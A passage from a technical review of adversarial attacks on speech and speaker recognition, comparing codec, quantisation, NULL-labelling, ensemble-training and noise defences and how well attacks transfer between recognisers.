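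This obstacle exists partly because the attacker had to make a chosen phrase appear in two transcripts. The adaptive tests did not cover attackers who would accept any wrong transcript. Even in the uninformed tests, an untargeted perturbation that works on many different recordings was harder to detect, with detection accuracy of 83% to 92%.

### Twenty-two transformations in speaker recognition

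*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) compares 22 transformations under the same conditions. Four change individual samples, three filter or downsample the audio, seven are speech or music codecs, and eight compress the acoustic features. The main experiments used an older statistical model rather than a deep network. This model identified ten enrolled speakers with 99.8% accuracy.

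The next table covers quantisation and the codecs, tested against attacks that did not account for the transformation. The two Euclidean attacks look for the smallest change that makes the model choose a wrong speaker. The narrow version stops as soon as the wrong speaker scores highest, while the confident version continues until that speaker's score leads by a wide margin. PGD had a budget of 0.002.

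| Transformation | Clean | Euclidean, narrow | Euclidean, confident | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantisation | 86.8% | 86.8% | 49.9% | 55.4% | 67.2% |
| Opus, 8 kbit/s | 88.6% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 14.1% | 23.3% |
| Speex, 11 kbit/s | 93.8% | 88.1% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| AMR, 6.6 kbit/s | 96.8% | 94.8% | 24.6% | 7.0% | 15.9% |
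| AAC, constant 15 kbit/s | 92.7% | 83.6% | 8.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| MP3, constant 24 kbit/s | 96.4% | 87.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AAC, variable rate | 99.8% | 89.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MP3, variable rate | 99.6% | 87.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every codec restored at least 83% accuracy against the narrow attack. The codecs did far worse against the confident attack and PGD, where both versions of MP3 offered practically no protection. An attacker could defeat MP3 without knowing about it by pushing the recording far enough past the decision boundary that compression could not bring it back.

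Running PGD for more steps sometimes made the attack less effective against a model defended by compression. With Speex, the model's accuracy was 6.6% against a 20-step attack and 21.8% against a 100-step attack. The extra steps strengthened the attack on the undefended model but did not make the perturbation more likely to survive compression.

### The codecs that withstood BPDA

The study then repeated the attacks, this time giving the attacker knowledge of the transformation. It used BPDA, replacing each non-differentiable step with the identity function in the backward pass. This worked against quantisation and variable-rate codecs. Under the narrow Euclidean attack, accuracy fell by 70 percentage points with AAC as the defence and by 60 with MP3, with little extra distortion.

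BPDA did not make FGSM or PGD more effective against codecs with a constant bit rate. The narrow Euclidean attack could still fool the model protected by these codecs, but for MP3 and AAC it needed a perturbation 18 to 20 dB larger than on the undefended model. The researchers had expected BPDA to work because earlier attacks using the same identity function had broken every image transformation they were tried on.

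To find out why, the researchers measured the Euclidean distance between recordings before and after each transformation. The distance was much larger for constant-rate codecs than for quantisation or variable-rate codecs. They explain that a codec gives more bits to the parts of a recording that matter most to listeners, so the decoded audio no longer lines up with the original in time. Using the identity function assumes that each sample has the same position in the input and the output.

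A simple calculation shows how much damage a small shift can do. Suppose the codec delays the audio by d samples at 16 kHz and changes nothing else. BPDA then applies each part of the gradient d samples too late. For a component of the perturbation at frequency f, the useful share of the step is

cos(2π · f · d / 16,000)

At 1,000 Hz, a shift of four samples (a quarter of a millisecond) makes the cosine of the phase shift zero, so the attack's step achieves nothing. A shift of eight samples makes the cosine −1, so the attack moves this component in exactly the wrong direction. The compressed speech would still sound the same.

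A constant delay would be easy to correct. For a shift that varies over the recording, the researchers suggest that future work could align the two waveforms with dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one signal to match another, or find a closer approximation to the codec. The bit-rate setting may not be the decisive factor, because the variable-rate codecs also changed the audio much less. A fairer comparison would use constant-rate and variable-rate codecs that distort the speech equally.

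Constant-rate codecs withstood BPDA but were vulnerable to other attacks. FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, reduced accuracy with constant-rate AAC from 76.4% to 23.1% once the attacker sent queries through the codec. The undefended model scored 19.8% under FAKEBOB, so AAC had lost nearly all of its benefit. Accuracy with constant-rate MP3 fell less, from 71.1% to 54.2%, but uninformed PGD had already reduced it to zero.

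Variable-rate codecs showed the reverse pattern. BPDA broke them easily, while FAKEBOB did less damage when it queried the model through the codec than when it ignored the codec. The researchers suspect that the changing bit rate makes the scores fluctuate, so the estimated gradients don't help the attack. Testing only one kind of attack could therefore have made either version of AAC look robust.

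### Transformations with adversarial training

In a second set of experiments, the researchers adversarially trained a small neural network that identifies 251 speakers, with and without a transformation in front of it. They left out the codecs because BPDA could not provide useful gradients through them. Poor gradients hinder the defender as well as the attacker in adversarial training, as they did with thermometer encoding.

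The PGD attacks in this table accounted for the transformation. The Kenansville attack discards some of a recording's components and rebuilds it from the rest.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.06% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 95.67% | 53.83% | 0.03% |
| With quantisation | 95.74% | 64.08% | 0.31% |
| With averaging of neighbouring samples | 93.59% | 43.12% | 0.03% |
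| With median of neighbouring samples | 92.76% | 44.13% | 0.17% |
| With downsampling | 95.32% | 44.06% | 0.69% |
| With feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% | 39.94% |

Three of the five transformations made adversarial training less effective against PGD. Quantisation added ten points, but the attack used BPDA to approximate the gradient through it, so some of this gain may come from errors in that approximation.

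Adversarial training alone did not protect against Kenansville, an attack that doesn't use gradients and makes larger changes than the training budget allows. In the tests on the older model, its changes were only about 9 dB below the speech, compared with 31 dB for PGD. Adding Kenansville examples to the training data did not help and considerably reduced accuracy on clean speech. Ordinary compression is also unlikely to help, because it can't restore the components the attack removes.

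Feature compression performed best. It groups similar frames of the recording into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average, leaving about a fifth as many frames. The clustering starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result differs from run to run. The attacker therefore has to average over many runs (EOT).

The 85.5% figure comes from an attack that averaged 50 runs per step. On a sample of 1,000 recordings, the researchers increased this to 275 runs and used smaller steps. Accuracy fell to 60.6%, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training alone under an attack with a similarly tuned step size. The advantage of feature compression shrank from about 32 points to less than 14. The stronger attack required 27,500 evaluations of the model per recording instead of 100.

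### How a neural codec quantises speech

Unlike MP3 and Opus, which follow rules that engineers wrote, a neural codec learns its rules from recordings. Its encoder network turns short stretches of audio into vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with entries from a fixed list, and a decoder network turns the entries back into sound.

Many neural codecs use residual vector quantisation, which works through several lists, called codebooks, in turn. Let r₁ be the vector from the encoder. The quantiser picks the nearest entry q₁ in the first codebook, subtracts it, and looks up what is left in the next codebook:

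rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

After N codebooks, the decoder receives the sum q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N, where N is the depth of the codec. A deeper codec reproduces the speech more accurately, but it may also reproduce more of the perturbation.

An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows what happens to a small change. Let the first codebook contain 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second −0.2, 0 and 0.2. For an encoder output of 0.73, the nearest entry in the first codebook is 0.5. This leaves 0.23, for which the nearest entry in the second codebook is 0.2, so the decoder receives 0.7. If an attacker moves the output to 0.74, the decoder still receives 0.7, so the change has no effect. Moving it to 0.76 makes 1 the nearest entry in the first codebook and leaves −0.24, which the second codebook rounds to −0.2. The decoder then receives 0.8, so a change of 0.03 in the encoder output has become a change of 0.1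 in the decoder's input.

Like simple rounding, the quantiser can remove or enlarge a small change in its input. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack needs an approximate gradient instead.

### Three attacks on the same codecs

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) used this setting to test whether a codec's apparent robustness depends on the attack. They placed three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 without retraining anything. They varied the depth from 2 to 32 codebooks and added MP3 and Opus for comparison.

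All three attacks were untargeted, limited the change per sample and took 100 steps of ε/40 from a random starting point. They differed only in how they computed the gradient:

- PGD used the gradient of the recogniser alone and ignored the codec.
- BPDA with EOT ran the real codec forwards and treated the whole codec as the identity function backwards. At each step it averaged over eight copies of the audio with slight added noise.
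- SoftVQ-PGD calculated gradients through the encoder and decoder and replaced only the quantiser with a smooth version.

The smooth quantiser does not pick a single entry. It blends all the entries eⱼ of a codebook, with more weight on those near the input r:

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − eₗ‖² / τ)

The output is the weighted average of the entries. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the nearest entry. During the attack, τ fell from about 1.0 to 0.1, so the smooth version gradually approached the real quantiser. The final test always used the real codec.

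In the numerical example, with τ = 0.1, an input of 0.73 to the first codebook gives weights of about 0.5%, 55% and 45% and an output of 0.722. An input of 0.74 gives an output of 0.735. The small change in input changes the output, whereas the real quantiser returns 0.5 for both inputs.

With only one number per entry, the identity function would also have pointed the attack in the right direction. With vectors, the difference is larger. Differentiating the weighted average gives

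(2/τ) · Cov(e)

where Cov(e) is the covariance matrix of the codebook entries under the weights w. The gradient passes mainly along directions in which the likeliest entries differ from one another, which are the directions in which a small push can change the quantiser's choice. The identity function treats all directions alike.

### Results on Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

Without a codec, the WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings was 5.25% for Whisper and 3.94% for wav2vec 2.0. Random noise within a budget of 0.001 barely changed either rate, while a PGD attack with the same budget raised them to 38.46% and 10.06%.

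The following table gives the WER for Whisper first and wav2vec 2.0 second. EnCodec and DAC used six codebooks and Mimi used 32, so each codec ran at about 4.5 kbit/s, compared with 256 kbit/s for uncompressed 16-bit audio at 16 kHz. The row without a codec shows the results of ordinary PGD at each budget.

| Codec | PGD, ε = 0.001 | BPDA with EOT, ε = 0.005 | BPDA with EOT, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
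| None (PGD throughout) | 38.46% / 10.06% | 76.78% / 17.38% | 95.52% / 34.12% |
| MP3, 8 kbit/s | 19.59% / 17.51% | 59.15% / 21.50% | 107.46% / 30.14% |
| Opus, 4.5 kbit/s | 19.22% / 16.66% | 21.87% / 21.85% | 55.08% / 46.97% |
| EnCodec | 10.53% / 5.67% | 7.10% / 6.93% | 24.66% / 18.84% |
| DAC | 11.07% / 6.28% | 7.03% / 5.66% | 16.09% / 14.23% |
| Mimi | 8.94% / 5.17% | 7.04% / 5.22% | 23.15% / 13.52% |

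Against an attacker who did not account for them, the neural codecs removed most of the damage on Whisper and about two-thirds or more of it on wav2vec 2.0. MP3 and Opus halved the errors on Whisper but made wav2vec 2.0 worse than it was with no defence. The low bit rate alone cannot explain the neural codecs' success, since Opus ran at the same rate.

On Whisper behind a neural codec, the informed attack, BPDA with EOT, did less damage than the uninformed attack despite having five times the budget, which is one of the warning signs of a poor gradient. It produced a WER of about 7% with a budget of 0.005, while the uninformed attack produced 9% to 11% with a budget of 0.001. The comparison is not exact, because one test used 500 recordings and the other used 1,000. The warning sign did not appear on wav2vec 2.0, where the two attacks did about the same damage.

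Prescott and colleagues checked the attacks by recording how far each one raised the loss of the complete system. BPDA with EOT hardly raised it, even with large budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD raised it much more on both recognisers. Anyone testing a codec can make the same check, because a low WER is little evidence of the codec's robustness if the loss did not rise during the attack.

At a budget of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD generally produced the highest WER of the three attacks, with the clearest increase at shallow and intermediate depths. Part of the protection measured earlier therefore came from the attack's inaccurate gradients. It is less clear how much of the increase in WER came from the smooth quantiser, because SoftVQ-PGD also used the true gradients of the encoder and decoder. An attack that kept those gradients and treated only the quantiser as the identity function would separate the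 two effects.

### The best depth depends on the attack

Under ordinary PGD, the WER often followed a U-shaped curve as the number of codebooks increased, because the codec damaged the speech itself when it used very few and preserved more of the perturbation when it used many. A developer who relied on this test would choose an intermediate number.

SoftVQ-PGD largely removed the dip in the curve. Adding codebooks lowered the WER or made little difference for most combinations of codec and recogniser, though not for DAC with Whisper. A plausible explanation is that a perturbation designed to survive quantisation does as much harm at an intermediate depth as at a greater one, so the developer gains nothing by discarding more of the speech.

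SoftVQ-PGD does not measure the worst case either, because Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth and did not rerun the attack from other starting points. A version tuned to each codec might do more damage.

### The case for compression

The strongest evidence for compression as a defence comes from images. In *Keep It Real*, by Räber and colleagues, a defence using the compression model CRDR stayed accurate even against attacks that used its true gradients, so at least one learned codec does more than mislead the attacker.

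A neural codec may still be worth using against attackers who do not know about it. The recogniser does not need retraining, and the WER of about 7% under the weak attack on Whisper suggests that the codec adds no more than about two percentage points of error on clean speech. Two points would be a substantial increase for a recogniser with an error rate of 5%.

Codecs might also do better against targeted attacks, which Prescott and colleagues left for future work. In *WaveGuard*'s experiments, an informed attacker needed a far louder perturbation to produce a particular phrase once the defence rebuilt the waveform. Causing any transcription error is easier than producing a chosen phrase, so a codec that fails to keep a transcript accurate could still make it harder to insert a spoken command.

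## Blocking attacks prepared on another model

An attacker who cannot see a recogniser's parameters or query it at length has to compute the attack on a surrogate model and rely on its transferability to the target. The surrogate and the target need not share an architecture, parameters or training data, as Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) point out in *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech and speaker recognition. An untargeted attack transfers if the target makes any error, but a targeted attack transfers only if the target produces the output the attacker chose.

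### Transfer and white-box robustness

The linear approximation of the loss shows how similar two models must be. Let a and b be the gradients of models A and B for the same recording. The attacker computes δ = ε · sign(a) on the surrogate A. On the target B, this changes the loss by about

ε · [ b₁ · sign(a₁) + … + b_N · sign(a_N) ]

Suppose all entries of b have the same magnitude, and the two gradients have the same sign for a share p of the samples. The transferred attack then has (2p − 1) times the effect of a white-box attack on B. If the signs agree for only 55% of the samples, the transferred attack has 10% of the white-box effect. In a ten-second clip at 16 kHz, that is still about 40 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

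A defender has to keep this sum small to block transfer from A, but resisting a white-box attack requires keeping |b₁| + … + |b_N| small, which is a stricter condition. For a recording of two samples with b = (3, −3) and both entries of a positive, the attack computed on A changes B's loss by 3ε − 3ε = 0, while an attack computed on B raises it by 6ε. A model can therefore block every attack from one surrogate and remain fully exposed to another surrogate, or to someone who steals its parameters. However, blocking only transfer constrains the model less and may reduce its accuracy on clean speech less.

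### NULL labelling

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* describes NULL labelling as a way to block transferability. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues proposed it in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017). They reason that two classifiers trained on similar data have similar boundaries between labels, so an adversarial example made on a surrogate model resembles a noisy copy of one made on the target. Ordinary classifiers usually give a noisy copy the same label as the original, so the attack transfers.

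NULL labelling adds a NULL label for invalid inputs. Unlike adversarial training, it teaches the model to move probability from the correct label to NULL as the perturbation grows. The shift is gradual because genuine inputs also differ slightly from the training data, so the model cannot simply reject every perturbed input.

The training has three steps.

1. The developer trains the classifier briefly on clean images.
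2. An attack changes validation images one pixel at a time until the classifier makes a mistake. The NULL probability for a given perturbation size is the share of images on which the attack succeeds with a smaller perturbation. If 40% of the images fail with fewer than 5% of their pixels changed, an image with 5% changed pixels gets a NULL probability of 0.4.
3. The developer trains the classifier on clean and perturbed images in equal proportion. The training program chooses the number of changed pixels at random, up to the point at which the NULL probability reaches 1.

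For a perturbed image with NULL probability p, the classifier learns to output these probabilities:

- NULL: p
- the correct label: q(1 − p)
- each other label: (1 − q)(1 − p) / (K − 1)

K is the number of real labels, and q is the probability the classifier should give the correct label on a clean image. Hosseini and colleagues set q to 0.9 for handwritten digits, which have ten labels. With p = 0.4, NULL gets 40%, the correct digit 54% and each wrong digit about 0.7%. NULL becomes the most likely answer when p exceeds q/(1 + q), which is about 47% for q = 0.9. The trained classifier should therefore still recognise slightly perturbed digits and reject heavily perturbed ones.

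Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on two image collections. Accuracy on clean digits was 99.46%, compared with 99.35% for an ordinary network, and accuracy on 43 kinds of German traffic sign was 97.37%, compared with 97.77%. The attackers trained their surrogates on 100 labelled digits or 150 labelled traffic signs, and some could also query the target. Even without queries, up to 78% of targeted attacks transferred to an ordinary digit classifier, but none transferred to the one with NULL labelling. For traffic signs, the transfer rate was close to zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for attacks that changed every pixel slightly. Perturbations of moderate size were the most dangerous, because they were large enough to cause errors but often too small for the classifier to reject. Queries helped the attackers little, since the target labelled most of them NULL.

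The digit result is weak evidence because digit classifiers are unusually easy to defend. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) note in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that turning every pixel black or white makes them similarly robust without any adversarial training. The traffic signs are a better test, but the attackers had small surrogates and no access to the target's gradients. A white-box attacker would look for a perturbation that scores a wrong label above both NULL and the correct label. A black-box attacker who knows the method could train a surrogate with the full procedure. In the experiments, attackers who could query the target gave their surrogate a NULL label, but they learned when to use it only from the target's replies.

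### What a reject label could mean in speech

Hosseini and colleagues tested NULL labelling only on images. It would be easiest to apply to speech models that output one label per recording, such as keyword spotters and speaker identifiers. A speaker verification system can already reject a speaker, so a NULL label would help only if it triggered a further check, such as a password request.

A transcript has no single label, so a developer would first have to decide what the recogniser should reject. In an attention model, the decoder could output NULL in place of the whole transcript. The training loss for a perturbed recording could then be

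−p · log P(NULL | x + δ) − (1 − p) · log P(y | x + δ)

where y is the correct transcript. This loss is lowest when NULL gets probability p and the correct transcript gets the rest.

In a CTC model, NULL could be an extra symbol for each frame, so the recogniser could reject only the part of the recording that seems altered. However, a ten-second clip at 50 frames a second requires 500 decisions. If the recogniser wrongly outputs NULL for 1% of clean frames, and these mistakes are independent, about 99% of clean clips will contain at least one false NULL. The system would need a further rule, such as rejecting only long runs of NULL.

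The NULL probability is also harder to set for speech than for images. The image method measures how large a perturbation must be to cause a mistake. If one wrong word counts as a mistake, a tiny perturbation is enough to cause one in most long recordings, and the recogniser would learn to reject ordinary noisy speech. If only a WER above 50% counts, the recogniser would accept recordings in which an attacker has changed a few important words.

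Rejecting a suspicious command does little harm in a voice assistant, which can ask the user to repeat it. Rejection works less well for live captioning, because the service cannot ask a speaker to start again and an attacker who wants to stop the captions succeeds whether the recogniser outputs wrong words or NULL.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues started from a fault in adversarial training with one-step attacks such as FGSM. This training can lower the loss on one-step examples by teaching the model to withstand harmful perturbations, but it can also do so just by hiding the gradients. In that case, the loss becomes so sharply curved around each training input that a single gradient step leads to a harmless perturbation.

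The evidence comes from Inception v3, which classifies photographs. A one-step white-box attack caused 69.6% errors on the ordinary model and 26.6% on a model trained against one-step attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the gradient step, the error rate on the trained model rose to 64.8%. One-step perturbations computed on a different, undefended model caused 36.3% errors on the trained model, more than those computed with its own gradients. The average size of the trained model's gradients had risen from 0.10 to 0.17, but they pointed in directions unhelpful to an attacker.

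Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data. Since training does not change these models, it cannot weaken the attacks computed on them. For each batch, the program picks either the model in training or one of the fixed models, and replaces half the images with one-step adversarial examples made on it. The developer can compute the fixed models' gradients once and store them.

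The next table gives error rates on photographs. The last column is the error rate under the most damaging of 20 attacks transferred from models not used in training.

| Model and training | Clean | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
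| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the error rate under transferred attacks by about seven points compared with one-step training, but reduced accuracy on clean images by up to two points. Adding a third fixed model brought almost no further improvement. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the model during training, not from the variety of sources. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, were about as effective as before, so the method blocks transferred attacks but doesn't make the model robust to an attacker who has access to it.

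A theorem in the paper limits the error under a future black-box attack, but only if that attack is not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. A 2017 competition showed how much this condition matters. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first round against 69 other entries, with 95.3% accuracy under transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then published the model, and most of the leading defences in the final round built on it. The final winner also averaged 95.3%, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the published model.

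### Comparing several recognisers

A defender can also use failed transfer to detect attacks. The system sends each recording to two different recognisers and rejects it if the transcripts differ too much. Suppose an attack makes the first recogniser output "open the front door". If the attack does not transfer, the second still outputs something close to what the speaker said, so the system rejects the recording.

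The limits of this method follow from the distances between transcripts. Let d(u, v) be the number of word changes needed to turn transcript u into transcript v. If the recognisers output u₁ and u₂, then for any third transcript t

d(u₁, u₂) ≤ d(u₁, t) + d(u₂, t)

Two recognisers with word error rates of 2% and 3.5% differ in at most about 5.5% of the words on average, so a detector that compares their transcripts can use a low threshold for clear speech. Noise and strong accents raise both error rates and cause more false alarms. When a targeted attack transfers, both recognisers output nearly the attacker's chosen phrase, so their transcripts again differ little and the detector accepts the recording.

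An untargeted attack is easier to detect even if it transfers, because two recognisers rarely make exactly the same mistakes. The detector cannot restore the transcript, though, so it does not help a user whose attacker only wants to prevent transcription. It also roughly doubles the computation.

An attacker who has both recognisers can minimise the sum of their losses for the phrase t, much as the informed attacker did against *WaveGuard*, so he does not need an attack on one to transfer to the other. If he has only one recogniser, the detector's success depends on how often targeted attacks transfer between speech models.

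### Do attacks on speech transfer?

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested gradient-based attacks on speech recognisers and found transfer from one model to another "*extremely* unlikely". Transfer failed even between two recognisers trained separately with the same data, architecture, settings and random seeds. The finding does not cover signal-processing attacks, which exploit the difference between human hearing and the features a recogniser extracts, and so depend less on the particular model.

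In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) investigated why adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognisers. On DeepSpeech, the rate of targeted transfer stayed at 0% whichever component they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies and made 4,050 adversarial examples, each of which the copy it was made on misrecognised with more than 99% confidence. They tested every example on the other four copies, then changed one part of the system at a time.

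| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Learned filters instead of fixed acoustic features | 60% |
| Convolutional instead of recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of one symbol per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer word sequences | 4% |

Attacks on speech transferred more often than attacks on images in the same network, so speech itself is not the obstacle. Fixed acoustic features, recurrent layers and long outputs all hindered transfer, and the recognisers in most earlier attack research had all three. Output length matters because every word must transfer, so if each word has an independent 80% chance, a ten-word phrase transfers in full only 11% of the time.

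These rates are not comparable with those of attacks under a fixed budget, because the attack penalised large perturbations but set no hard limit on their size. The experiment also suggests that the 2020 finding might not last. Recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 learn their own filters from the waveform and have no recurrent layers, so transfer should be easier for them.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* argues instead that transfer depends more on how robust the perturbation is than on how similar the models are, and that the failed attacks were fitted too closely to DeepSpeech. Its main example is CommanderSong, which hides commands in music and optimises the perturbation to survive random noise, so the perturbation cannot depend on the fine details of one model. CommanderSong's examples transferred from an open-source Kaldi recogniser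 to one by the Chinese company iFlytek. However, changes hidden in a song can be larger than a faint noise added to speech, so this result does not show that quiet perturbations transfer.

### Targeted transfer between self-supervised models

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) obtained much higher transfer rates with quiet noise. They took 85 LibriSpeech sentences, each three to seven seconds long, and gave each an unrelated target sentence of similar length. The attack minimised the combined loss of two self-supervised recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, for 10,000 steps. The researchers kept the perturbation that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec. The perturbation budget was 0.015, and the noise was on average 30 dB below the speech.

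The table shows results on nine of the twelve models that were not used to make the examples. Targeted success is 1 minus the WER against the attacker's sentence, with a minimum of zero. The last column gives the WER against the correct transcript, capped at 100%.

| Target model | Self-supervised pretraining data | Targeted success | WER, correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
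| Data2Vec-Large | Audiobooks | 66.0% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base | Audiobooks | 50.4% | 100% |
| WavLM-Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC-Large | None | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 5.9% | 86.4% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

Much of the apparent contradiction with Abdullah's results comes from whether the attacker wants a chosen sentence or just a wrong transcript. Targeted attacks transferred well only to models with self-supervised pretraining, and best when the surrogates had learned from similar data. On the four models without such pretraining, the attacker's sentence hardly appeared, but most of the transcript was still wrong. A service that needs accurate transcripts therefore cannot rely on targeted attacks failing to transfer.

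To test whether pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 networks without it and measured success as the percentage of matching characters. Two unrelated sentences match in 15% to 20% of their characters, so lower scores mean failure. Attacks between pretrained models mostly reached 25% to 46%. Success was between 2% and 11% when only one of the two models, surrogate or target, was pretrained, and only about 20% when neither was. Pretraining was not sufficient, however, since pretrained models fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech were poor surrogates for larger networks.

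During the attack, Olivier and colleagues also ran the surrogate with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. Without dropout, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred. This supports the argument that earlier attacks had adapted too closely to one model, although dropout did not help when the models lacked self-supervised pretraining.

Two further experiments varied how much the attacker demanded. On an image classifier with ten labels, an attack that set only the top label transferred more than 30% of the time. As the attacker also fixed the second, third and later labels, the rate fell towards chance (10%), while white-box success stayed above 95%. In the speech experiment, the attacks tried to make five small Conformer recognisers add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise correct transcript. On average, 18% transferred,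 compared with 0% in earlier tests with whole sentences.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that an attack with a detailed target transfers only if the two models share many features. A recogniser trained only on transcripts can use any features that identify the words, so two such models may share few. Self-supervised training makes a model predict missing parts of the audio, which requires it to learn most of what the audio contains, so two models trained this way may share more. Olivier and colleagues argue for this explanation but did not measure how many features the models share.

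The result weakens detectors that compare recognisers. Targeted success was 88.0% and 87.2% on the two surrogates, so by the inequality above their transcripts differed in at most about a quarter of the words, although the attack did not try to make them match. A strict threshold might still catch many of these examples. A detector that pairs a self-supervised model with one trained from scratch would have caught nearly all of them, because only the self-supervised model produced the attacker's sentence. An attacker who knows about the second model could add that model's loss to the attack, but would probably need a louder perturbation.

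Later experiments also found that attacks often transfer poorly between families of models. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that attacks transferred between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, raising the WER from 2% to as much as 19%, but had no effect on Whisper. wav2vec 2.0 was about twice as effective a surrogate as HuBERT. The paper gives several reasons for Whisper's resistance, including its different input features, its training on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and a decoder that can use context to correct a damaged sound. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues had already found limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a transformer in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021). In Liao and colleagues' tests, most perturbations made on Whisper-small had little effect on recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, though the resynthesised speech had more.

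### Fine-tuned copies of public models

An attacker avoids these barriers if the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model. *TransferBreaker* fine-tuned four public recognisers on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic to test this case. Attacks computed on the public models, without any queries to the targets, raised the average WER of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Increasing the Polish training data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by only four to five points, to about 82%.

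In its simplest form, the proposed defence fine-tunes the recogniser on adversarial examples made on the public model, as such an attacker would make them. This works well until the attacker trains a surrogate with the same method on other data. The complete version therefore makes half of its training examples with a mixture of gradients. The first steps of each attack rely almost entirely on the public model's gradient, and by the last step the gradient of the model in training has equal weight. The training loss is

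L(f(x), y) + 4 · L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² / d

Here f is the model being trained, h(x + δ) is its internal representation of the attacked speech, h₀(x) is the public model's representation of the clean speech, and d is the number of values compared. The last term penalises changes in the representation caused by the attack. Because h₀ is fixed, the model cannot minimise this term by giving every recording the same representation. Without the term, the WER under attacks prepared on the public model was 1.7 to 4.7 points higher.

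The following WERs are averages over two languages (Polish and Portuguese) and three recognisers (Whisper-medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, a multilingual model). In the last column, the attacker knew the defence and trained a surrogate model with it.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack from public model | Attack from defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | – |
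| Examples from the public model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Examples from the public model and the model in training | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| Complete method | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on examples from the public model gave better results than standard adversarial training, both on clean speech and against the simple attack it was designed for. Against an informed attacker, who copied the defence, more than half the words were wrong. The complete method was one point worse against the simple attack and almost 14 points better against the informed one, but a transcript with 43% wrong words is still useless for most purposes. Most of this gain came from the simpler combination in the fourth row, and the mixed gradients and extra loss term added only about two points.

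All these attacks were untargeted. Olivier and colleagues tested something close to targeted attacks on versions of one pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network fine-tuned on 1, 10 or 960 hours of transcribed speech. Attacks made on one version reproduced between 43% and 81% of the target characters on another. Fine-tuning alone is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker from inserting much of a chosen sentence, at least in models of this family.

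## Adding random noise to the audio

A defender can also add random noise to each recording before the model receives it. People can follow speech over a hissing telephone line, and a good recogniser should too. An attacker's perturbation depends on precise sample values, so the noise should disrupt the attack more than the speech. The method takes almost no computation and needs no change to the recogniser. Most tests use Gaussian noise, which changes each sample by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

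### When noise weakens an attack

The linear approximation of the loss shows a gap in this reasoning. If n is the noise,

L(x + δ + n) ≈ L(x) + (g₁δ₁ + … + g_Nδ_N) + (g₁n₁ + … + g_Nn_N)

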